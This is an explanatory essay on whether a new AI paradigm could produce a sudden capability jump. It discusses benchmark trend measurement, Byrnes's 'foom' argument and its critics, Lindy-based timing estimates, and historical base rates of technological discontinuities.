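# Post-LLM architectures and sudden capability shocks: how to weigh rumours of unreleased models against public evidence

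## What a sudden capability shock would be

A capability shock is a large gain in what the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that arrives without public warning. The gain must also exceed what the earlier rate of progress would have produced in the same time. Nearly all of today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers expect a different approach to overtake LLMs suddenly, perhaps from a small or secretive laboratory. Others expect any successor to arrive piece by piece and roughly follow the existing trend. There are also rumours that one company or another already has such a system and has not shown it. This leaves the questions of how likely a shock is and how much a rumour of one should change the views of someone who can see only the public evidence.

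### LLMs, transformers and LSTMs

An LLM is a neural network trained mainly to predict text. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds it passages split into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares its prediction for each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more probable. Developers then usually train the network further with human feedback, in which people rate its answers, and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour outputs that earn a reward, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Heavy use of reinforcement learning produced the "reasoning models" of late 2024 onwards, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. The weights normally stay fixed after release. A chatbot can use earlier parts of a conversation without changing the weights.

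Almost every LLM is a transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central component, attention, lets each token draw information from earlier tokens. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of each token up to that point, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and sums the values weighted by those proportions. The output for token i is the sum over j ≤ i of a(i,j)·v(j), where the proportions a(i,j) come from applying softmax to q(i)·k(j)/√d, and d is the number of entries in a key. In the phrase "the keys to the old cabinet are", attention can carry information from "keys" directly to the position where the network predicts the verb, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer.

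Transformers displaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a store of fixed size. At each step it computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1, that set how much of the old store to keep and how much new material to add. Information from a thousand tokens back has to survive a thousand of these updates. Training is also slow, because each step has to wait for the previous one. A transformer trains on all positions of a text at once, which makes full use of parallel chips. Its drawback is the amount of computation it needs for long texts. A thousand tokens require about half a million query–key comparisons, and two thousand tokens about two million.

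The move from LSTMs to transformers changed the architecture, which is the way a network's computation is laid out. The data and training task could stay the same. A smaller, more recent example is Inkling 2 Mini, which the company Thinking Machines released in November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, describes it as a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times. It scores well for the number of weights it uses at any moment, which is a gain in efficiency but not a record in ability.

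A paradigm is broader than an architecture. It is a whole way of building AI systems, including what they learn from and when they learn. Continual learning would be a change of paradigm, because a system would keep updating its own weights after release, based on the work it does. That system could still use the same transformer architecture as today's models. A rumoured "post-transformer" model, on the other hand, may only be able to process long documents with less compute.

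### Jumps, unveilings and expectations shocks

A "sudden leap" can mean three different things. The first is a capability jump, a gain over the previous best system that is larger than the earlier trend would predict for the time elapsed. The second is the unveiling of a capability that a developer already had. The developer's internal lead is the time between when it first had the capability and when outsiders could use or verify it. The third is an expectations shock, a sudden change in beliefs or prices, whether or not any system has become more capable.

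An invented company, Larch, shows how they come apart. Suppose that the best public model scored 100 on some index on 1 January, and that the best score has for years risen by 12 points a year. The trend for 1 July is then 106. On that day Larch releases a model, and the release could go in any of these ways:

| Event | Larch's score | Larch finished the model | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump only | 118 | Late June | Almost none: the model comes out with a dry technical report and few people try it |
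| Unveiling only | 106 | Early March | Almost none: everybody expected a model about this good |
| Expectations shock only | 105 | Late June | Rivals' shares fall, because investors had not thought that anyone could sell such a model so cheaply |

In the unveiling case, Larch held its model for four months. But if every laboratory holds every model for about four months, the public trend is the private one shifted later, with the same slope. Holding models back produces an apparent jump only when the length of the delay changes, for instance when a company skips two releases and publishes the third. On the day of release, outsiders could not tell that apart from a true jump. In the expectations case, nothing became possible on 1 July beyond what the trend would have delivered anyway. DeepSeek's release of January 2025 has much in common with that case. It upset share prices, although Epoch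 AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scores the model below OpenAI's earlier o1.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the usual unit for the size of a jump, years of past progress. It extrapolates past progress on some measure, looks for an advance substantially above the extrapolation, and counts how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. In its example, the trend in machine chess has a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years. The size of a jump is the new score minus the trend's score for that date, divided by the earlier yearly rate. For Larch's 118, that is (118 − 106)/12, or one year. Because the unit is time, it also allows comparisons between different technologies, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses it to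 identify ten past events worth more than a century each.

Applying the formula to AI requires a measure that stays useful as models improve. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score) don't, because models soon reach the top score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's overview, into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. It fits these values jointly so that a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near zero, a model far above it scores near 100%, and in between the score rises roughly in a straight line. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other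 models tested on both benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well at one thing tend to do well at others. Epoch AI found that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

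The index has risen faster since 2024. In one analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In a later analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds growth of 14 points a year since September 2024 for reasoning models, against 6 for non-reasoning models. The two analyses split the trend at different dates, so the difference between 14 and 15 means little.

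Those figures also contain a real jump. For mid-December 2024, the trend for non-reasoning models gives a score of about 134, and the upper end of the 90% prediction interval is near 139. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out that week and scores 142.7. That is about 8 points above the trend, or well over a year of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. The gain came from a change in training, since o1 was still an LLM. The jump does not count as a capability shock because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 three months earlier.

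The newest record is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the recent rate, a five-point gain would take about four months, but this one took a little over two. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend line, which stood near 168 that day; this lead is larger because Astra was already above the line. The score is at the upper edge of the 90% interval (roughly 164 to 174), and Epoch AI had just changed its scoring method, which moved the stronger models by about a point on average. Bogaart and her colleagues call the result "just one data point". According to Zvi, in *AI #195*, a second came within the month, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the index.

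The rate of 14 points a year may be out of date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports on an investigation at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate draws on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that, on public models alone, one can still argue that there was a single step up and the rate is otherwise unchanged. The documented yardstick for judging public releases therefore remains 14 points a year, though there is a fair chance that it is too low.

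A deeper objection to such arithmetic is that benchmark data may only rank models, as *General capability* says, in which case a gain of five points at 170 need not equal a gain of five points at 130. We could still say that a model matches the best one of eighteen months ago, because that depends only on order. But we couldn't reliably say that a new frontier model is five months ahead of the trend, because that assumes the trend continues in a straight line to scores no model had reached. The size of a jump at the frontier, measured in months, is therefore a rough figure at first. A more reliable one comes later, from the time competitors take to catch up.

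Whether an acceleration shows up also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI looked for one in four measures and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not aimed at these conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for this test and could easily have missed an acceleration. Perfect scores are a further problem, because under a logistic curve they imply unlimited capability, so the analyst has to set them somewhere below 100%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out how much the revised index depends on that choice.

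### What counts as public evidence

An outsider who hears of a jump in capability can look for evidence in papers, open weights, independent test results, system cards, checkable proofs and products in use. These sources differ mainly in how much the outsider has to trust the developer.

Other researchers can repeat the work in a paper if it describes the method in enough detail. But success in a small network may not carry over to a large one, and few outsiders can afford to find out. Open weights let outsiders check more, because anyone with the hardware can download the network and test it on tasks that its developer didn't choose. Bogaart and her colleagues, for example, describe an offline test in which Epoch AI's researchers had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

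When a company doesn't release a model's weights, outsiders can still test the model through the company's service, and their results are often more mixed than the launch announcement. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Artificial Analysis (2026) also measured gains, including 69% for Astra against 60% for Sol on a test of business workflows. But Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark of professional tasks. By the usual Elo formula, Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons.

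Such testing depends on access. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, a weaker model replaced it on roughly 8% of tasks because of Anthropic's safety filters. Anthropic never released Claude Mythos 5 publicly, so independent evaluators could not test it.

For a model like that, the main public document is the system card, in which the developer describes its own tests of the model and the risks it found. System cards can contain facts that nobody outside the company could measure. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.5 or more, some weeks before METR's investigators arrived at a factor of about two. But the developer chooses the tests and decides what to leave out.

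Mathematical proofs are the opposite case, because a reader need not trust the developer about the result. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language. In *AI #196*, Zvi relays a claim from November 2026 that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. His account is second-hand, but anyone who has the file can run the check and then confirm that the theorem it states is the Riemann hypothesis. Even a valid proof would not show how much of the work Alpöge did.

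Evidence from products in use arrives slowly, but it is the hardest to fake. Customers bring messy problems that no benchmark contains, and they stop paying if the system fails. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts built on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the systems handle far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts predict. He writes that the length of tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. His figures cover only two companies and leave out Anthropic, which had not published comparable data, but they are still a reason to ask whether any reported jump in capability has shown up in real work yet.

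## Arguments for and against a sudden jump from a new approach

That evidence all concerns existing systems, whereas the case for a sudden jump from a new approach rests mostly on argument. The fullest version of that argument is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, a physicist by training, works on the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute. He expects a small group to go from a system that hardly anyone finds interesting to superintelligence within two years. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. "Foom" is an old nickname for such a rapid rise.

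### From the brain to a sudden jump

Byrnes argues from the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He regards it as a single general learning algorithm that begins life nearly blank. The instructions for building it have to fit into about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a fairly simple, undiscovered learning method far more powerful than today's LLMs.

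The brain proves that a physical system can learn this well, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard the method is to find. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades and, as Byrnes points out, still disagree about what its layers do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1* that a thirty-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, yet it still took many years of research to get from that core to the current models.

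Byrnes next explains why nobody would notice the new method for a long time. LLMs became useful early because they learn by imitating human text, which in his view gives them a lot of ability quickly but caps them near what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He argues that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes very little more. Until a brain-like system could do things that LLMs can't, it would produce toy demonstrations and perhaps a few niche products, and most people in AI would ignore it.

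Byrnes thinks a system built on the new approach would be so cheap to train that its developers would feel little pressure to earn revenue for more chips, and that their engineers would rather improve it than turn it into a product. He doubts they would use it much even internally before it became superintelligent. If he is right, outsiders would hear of it late, and would see roughly the same thing two years before the breakthrough as twenty years before it. The lack of public signs therefore doesn't count against his view, but it doesn't support a rumour that somebody has succeeded either.

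The last step is the most extreme. Once the new approach does anything impressive, Byrnes expects that 0 to 30 person-years of further research will take it to superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs automate AI research. He expects the step to take zero to two years of calendar time, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that reaches both impressive results and superintelligence in the same week.

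Byrnes also guesses that training would take about a thousandth of the computing power that LLM developers were using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth is 2×10²². Ten Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would finish in about 23 days. One commenter priced 3×10²³ operations at about $200,000 in mid-2025, so this run would cost around $13,000. On those numbers, tens of thousands of groups could do it. But the figure of a thousandth comes from Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

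Byrnes puts the jump "probably 5 to 25 years" away and is sceptical that anyone will get there in under five. So even he does not expect it before about 2030, and his argument gives little support to a rumour that some laboratory already has such a system.

### What Byrnes said in 2026

In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes admitted that, if pressed earlier, he would have guessed that LLMs would be less capable than they had become. He also withdrew his prediction that they would "plateau", saying that chess engines haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He now claims only that in some respects LLMs will never be as powerful as a human brain.

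The main ability Byrnes thinks LLMs lack is building new ideas on top of other new ideas for years. Over thousands of years, people invented language, mathematics and the modern economy with no outside source of training data. Byrnes doesn't think millions of LLMs in a sealed box could do the same, because most of what an LLM knows is in its weights, which stay fixed while it works. Any new ideas have to fit in its limited context window. He thinks an LLM might come up with an important new mathematical concept but could not then spend months building a field on it.

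Nobody can run the sealed-box experiment, but Byrnes suggested a smaller one that is feasible. He would spend a year inventing a complicated, unusual programming language and keep it off the internet. He guessed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would use the language less well than he could. Results from mathematics are starting to bear on his claim too. In 2025 he cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that remains unsolved despite a large prize. If the reported proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge holds up, LLMs can contribute more to open problems than he seemed to expect, although a single proof is a smaller achievement than a new field.

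Byrnes also argued that outsiders might underrate the right research because a component of a brain-like system may do nothing for LLMs. Similarly, expertise in aeroplanes doesn't necessarily help anyone build rockets, and a new heat tile for rockets doesn't make aeroplanes fly better. When the interviewer asked for details of the missing method, Byrnes declined to give them because he thinks the world isn't ready for it. That is consistent with believing the method is dangerous, but it means nobody else can check the most important part of his case.

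### Would weaker versions come first?

The standard argument against a sudden jump comes from "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If a method could make someone a fortune, other people are probably looking for it already, and somebody will find and sell a crude version before anyone has a good one. Progress then looks continuous, though it can still be fast. Christiano counts a transition as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate.

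Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of foom, accepts that crude versions of a new approach come first but doubts that they are worth much. In a 2021 discussion of the essay with Christiano, he gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago. The pile was almost critical an hour before it reached a self-sustaining reaction, but earlier piles had produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these were much less useful than a slightly slower aeroplane would have been.

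Byrnes concedes a good deal to Christiano, writing that it is "rather rare" for a very profitable technology to make a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Most of these are poor matches for AI. Suitcase makers, for example, were not spending billions of dollars a year on improving their product. Nuclear fission is closer, but it depended on missing basic physics, which physicists used soon after they had it. Byrnes replies that AI may also lack basic understanding. That is possible, but four examples don't show how often such breakthroughs happen. The next section looks at the historical record more systematically.

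Greenblatt thinks Christiano's argument has a better form than the one *Foom & Doom 1* answers, which concerns why nobody has found the method already. The better form adds that developers will have a weaker version of the method before the complete one, and that they can combine it with LLMs and run it on far more chips than the efficient version will eventually need. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. On this view, the new approach may well speed up progress, but the public would see some of that progress coming.

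Byrnes answered that imitation and brain-like learning don't combine well. If a module in Alice's brain made her repeat whatever Bob says in a given situation, even when she didn't understand it, he argues that it would hinder her learning. Children without a grammatical language to copy have also created one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Greenblatt replied that LLMs do more than repeat text, since training on random code makes them better at many other tasks. People also learn from what others say and do, and he sees no reason why a new system couldn't do so with much more data than a child gets. Neither man can settle this in advance, because nobody has the new system to experiment with, but a single useful way to combine imitation with brain-like learning would be enough to prove Greenblatt right.

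In another exchange, one commenter argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so each component of the brain's algorithm was probably useful when it appeared. If there are, say, twenty components, researchers could find a few, get a limited or very expensive system, and then need years to find the rest. A second commenter objected that engineers might find the parts in a different order. Engine builders developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. This objection seems right to me about the order of discovery, but it matters only if researchers are copying the brain rather than looking for anything that improves performance.

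The two sides also read the history of Go differently. During one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40. Greenblatt notes that a single run can make progress look faster than it is, and that computer Go as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes suggests that LLMs correspond to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that this comparison doesn't favour a basement project, because it implies that LLMs do a large share of human work first and that a well-equipped laboratory then overtakes them with vast computing power.

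From AlphaZero's results, he also estimates that ten times more computing power moves a system up by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would then take about 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI in general, around the level of top human experts, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times more (10 to the power of 5.5/1.2). Scaling up the $13,000 training run above would cost about $4 million at a factor of 300 and about $500 million at a factor of 40,000. A small group could afford $4 million, but $500 million would require a large company or a very well-funded start-up, unless the algorithm improved along the way.

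Byrnes expects a brain-like system to improve quickly. He says he can't think of anything that could hold researchers up for years once they have a system that is clearly on the right track. Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency could. The first version might need a thousand times more computation than the brain, and closing that gap could take a long time, as it has with LLMs. In a note of July 2026, Byrnes replied that the long series of efficiency gains in LLMs reflects their dependence on data and computing power, so a brain-like system need not repeat it.

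Even if Byrnes is right about the method, progress in LLMs works against a shock, because the size of a capability jump depends on the best system already available. As LLMs improve, a new approach has to be more capable before anyone notices it, but it also has less room to surpass them.

### Alexander's estimate of when a successor arrives

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can, must be far away because LLMs can't become AGI. He accepts the premise about LLMs for the sake of argument, then uses Lindy's Law to consider how long the wait for a new paradigm might be. Lindy's Law is the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given number of years will, on average, last about that many more.

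The rule follows from a simple assumption. Suppose that an approach leads its field for T years in total, and that we are looking at it at a random moment, when a fraction f of that time has passed. Its age is then a = fT, and the time it has left is a(1/f − 1). This is less than t whenever f is greater than a/(a + t). Since f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that something displaces the approach within t years is

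P = t/(a + t).

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance of another advance that large within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the figures are sixteen years and a little over five. He argues that somebody who thinks AGI needs another advance as large as the transformer should therefore still give it a 25% chance of arriving within three years.

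The answer depends heavily on which event starts the clock. Alexander's list of landmarks allows several choices:

| Landmark | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 1 year 4 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
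| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years 4 months | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | about 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The formula doesn't favour one row over another. The right-hand column rests on the same assumption as the three-year figure, and it leaves a one-in-four chance that transformers still lead in 2053. If nothing has displaced the transformer by 2033, it will be 16 years old and the estimated median wait will have grown from nine years to sixteen. That is reasonable for someone who knows only the transformer's age, but people following AI know much more. Alexander uses some of that knowledge when he treats the Lindy figure as an upper bound, on the grounds that the number of researchers is growing fast and AI will soon help them.

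Another difficulty is that most of his landmarks were important additions to existing approaches, not replacements for them. Reasoning models, for example, are transformers, which are a form of deep learning. Since 1967, the gaps between landmarks have shrunk from 43 years to 7, 5 and then 2. Part of that acceleration may only reflect memory, since recent advances still look important and many older ones no longer do.

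Most importantly, a jump can come years after the discovery behind it. The transformer appeared in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. To get from Alexander's 25% to the chance of a capability shock, we have to multiply it by the chance that a new paradigm brings a jump and the chance that such a jump comes without warning. As an illustration, if one in ten new paradigms brought a jump without warning, the chance of a shock within three years would be 2.5%.

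### Does existing computing power shorten the wait?

Alexander expects the next delay to be much shorter than the transformer's five years. He argues that most of that time went into scaling up, which the companies have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough chips to train models the size of a human brain.

This argument is persuasive about the chips, but between 2017 and 2022 developers also collected data, learned how to keep large training runs stable and worked out how to train on human feedback, which Alexander lists as a separate landmark. They would have to repeat some of that work for a very different method. The method might also run badly on hardware that suits transformers, and the existing data centres are busy serving paying customers.

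Plentiful computing power makes a sudden jump more likely because it lets a laboratory go from a small experiment to a huge model in months. But it also makes a crude, wasteful version of the method worth running sooner, as Greenblatt argues, and that gives outsiders an earlier warning. Both effects favour companies that own large data centres. A small, secretive laboratory benefits only if the method needs very little computation, in which case the existing data centres hardly matter.

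Alexander also predicts that the leading laboratories won't bother with new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which progress resumes where it left off and at the same rate. Reasoning models, the most recent landmark on his list, didn't follow that pattern. They started well above the older trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index and have since improved more than twice as fast as other models. However, an established company introduced them, with a public preview, which supports the idea that existing laboratories absorb new methods.

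### Who expects a new paradigm

Many prominent researchers think something beyond larger LLMs is necessary, but they don't necessarily expect a sudden jump. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2025 that scaling up LLMs alone will not lead to human-level AI. Alexander describes him as expecting the successor to come from within deep learning. But in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun rejected the idea that somebody will make a secret discovery and switch on human-level AI one day, and said progress would be gradual.

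Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research. He said that current models generalise much worse than people do, and estimated that a system that learns like a human was 5 to 20 years away, which is close to Byrnes's range. But he also said that he now considered it more important than he once had to release powerful AI gradually, so that people can see it.

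The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2022 that scaling won't produce AGI and that the field needs new architectures. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bet that another architecture as important as the transformer remains to be found, and Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* cites this as support. The headline overstates the remark, because someone can expect a better architecture without thinking that the present one has reached its limit. Marcus also concludes that spending trillions on data centres makes no sense. That follows only if the new architecture can't use them, but Alexander expects that it will use them.

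People on the other side expect LLMs to lead to AGI. Byrnes guesses that they make up more than 95% of those working on AI safety, alignment and governance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the current line of development to produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years. One participant in the online discussion of Byrnes's ideas was less certain, and put the chance that LLMs turn out to be the key paradigm at about 65% if AGI arrives before 2035. That estimate used a broad definition of the LLM paradigm, which included reinforcement learning on top of an LLM.

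AI researchers in general have been more doubtful. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The wording leaves unclear whether reasoning models and similar additions count as current approaches. The survey also predates the models of 2026, and doubts about scaling don't show whether an alternative would arrive suddenly.

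### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether parts of a new approach will improve LLMs before the full approach works. Greenblatt expects that they will, and that the leading companies will then adopt them, producing a steeper trend that the public can see. Byrnes expects the parts to be useless until late in development. His view becomes less likely each time developers successfully borrow a component from brain-like research, and would become somewhat more likely after a long run of failed attempts.

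People who expect a sudden jump and those who doubt it also disagree about how much work it would take to get from the first impressive system to a superhuman one. If it takes 30 person-years of research and a few million dollars of computing, a small group could do it before anyone caught up. If it takes years of efficiency improvements, or a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, a small group probably couldn't. Go is the best-studied example, but unlike most of what people want from AI, it has fixed rules and a clear winner.

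Byrnes classes LLMs with search engines and programming libraries, as useful research tools that won't become researchers themselves. Anthropic's estimate that AI was already speeding up its research by a factor of 1.5 or more makes this view harder to defend. If LLMs do find the next paradigm, the companies with the best LLMs and the most chips will probably find it first. Such a company could still surprise the public, even though its work would already be widely watched.

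## How often past technologies and AI methods have jumped

The history of earlier methods gives some idea of how often a new one brings a jump and how large the jump tends to be. The broadest count comes from AI Impacts, whose researchers searched between 2015 and 2020 for abrupt advances in the history of technology. Byrnes accepts that such breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields but says AI may be an exception, so the count is only a starting point.

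### Jumps in 38 technological trends

The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and the public, to whom they offered a bounty. For each candidate, they looked for a measure with a long record, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day. They then calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new data point was.

AI Impacts counted an advance as a jump if it came at least 10 years ahead of the earlier trend, and as a large jump if it came at least 100 years ahead. It called a jump robust if the researchers judged that trend regular enough for the new point to be a clear break.

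Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump and 15 had a large one. Only 12 had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of those jumps. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. Telecommunications bandwidth, the energy of particle accelerators and deaths from syphilis after the arrival of penicillin had no jumps of ten years or more.

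The frequency depended heavily on what the trend measured:

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A physical quantity, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
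| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A single feature can jump because somebody decides to pay for it. The builders of the Eiffel Tower set out to build very high, and its height was about 10,000 years ahead of a trend that had been rising very slowly. Doing a whole job better, by contrast, usually takes many separate improvements. Six trends are too few to prove this difference, but AI benchmarks show a similar pattern.

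### Problems with using the count as a base rate

AI Impacts chose trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. The frequencies also depend heavily on the unit. About a third of the trends had a robust large jump at some point, but the average trend had a 0.1% chance of one per year and a 1.4% chance per new data point.

For AI, the per-record and per-year rates of large jumps give incompatible answers. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changed hands 17 times after February 2024. A 1.4% chance of a large jump per record implies a 21% chance of at least one in 17 records, whereas a 0.1% chance per year implies about 0.25% over two and a half years. The second figure is closer to what people usually mean by a base rate, but neither is reliable for a field that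 sets a new record every couple of months.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises. Recent AI progress has also been speeding up, so the size of a jump in AI is ambiguous in the same way.

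Most importantly, the study's threshold of ten years' progress is far too high for AI. At the ECI's earlier rate of 8 points a year, that is 80 points, but only 55 points separate GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 119, from Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The smallest jump that AI Impacts would count is therefore larger than all the progress since early 2022. Neither of the study's two AI examples met the threshold. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and the best chess programs had no ten-year jump in playing strength between 1984 and 2018. Neither result rules out a jump of three or four years, which would be very large by current standards.

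AI Impacts concluded that the default chance of a large discontinuity around AGI is quite low, and found the arguments for treating AGI as an exception uncompelling, though "not decisively so". It left out cases where a measure rises from zero for the first time, which matters because a new kind of AI might first attract attention by doing something no earlier system could do at all.

### The transformer as a test case

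The change from LSTMs to transformers is a better guide to AI, since researchers can train both designs on the same text and compare them. It was also less abrupt than it may seem. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, which let it look back at the relevant words of the original sentence. By 2016 other researchers had tried self-attention, which relates the words of one text to each other. In 2017 a Google team produced the transformer by removing the recurrent part, keeping the attention and adding several refinements. Attention had been public for three years by then, although few people in the field expected it to work so well alone.

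LSTMs were improving predictably at the time. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues showed that the error of LSTM language models follows a power law, meaning it falls by a fixed percentage each time the training data grows by a fixed factor. They also found that changing the architecture usually lowered the curve without making it steeper. If that were true of transformers, they would save the same proportion of computation at every scale. But all the language models they tested were recurrent, so the results left that question open.

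Anson Ho and colleagues made an early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to published results from 103 transformers and 127 other systems, and estimated that a non-transformer would need about 7 times as much computation to match a transformer. All algorithmic improvements over the nine years they studied came to a factor of about 20,000. Because such factors multiply, the transformer's share is log 7/log 20,000, or about 20%. By this measure the transformer was a real but modest jump, equal to nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

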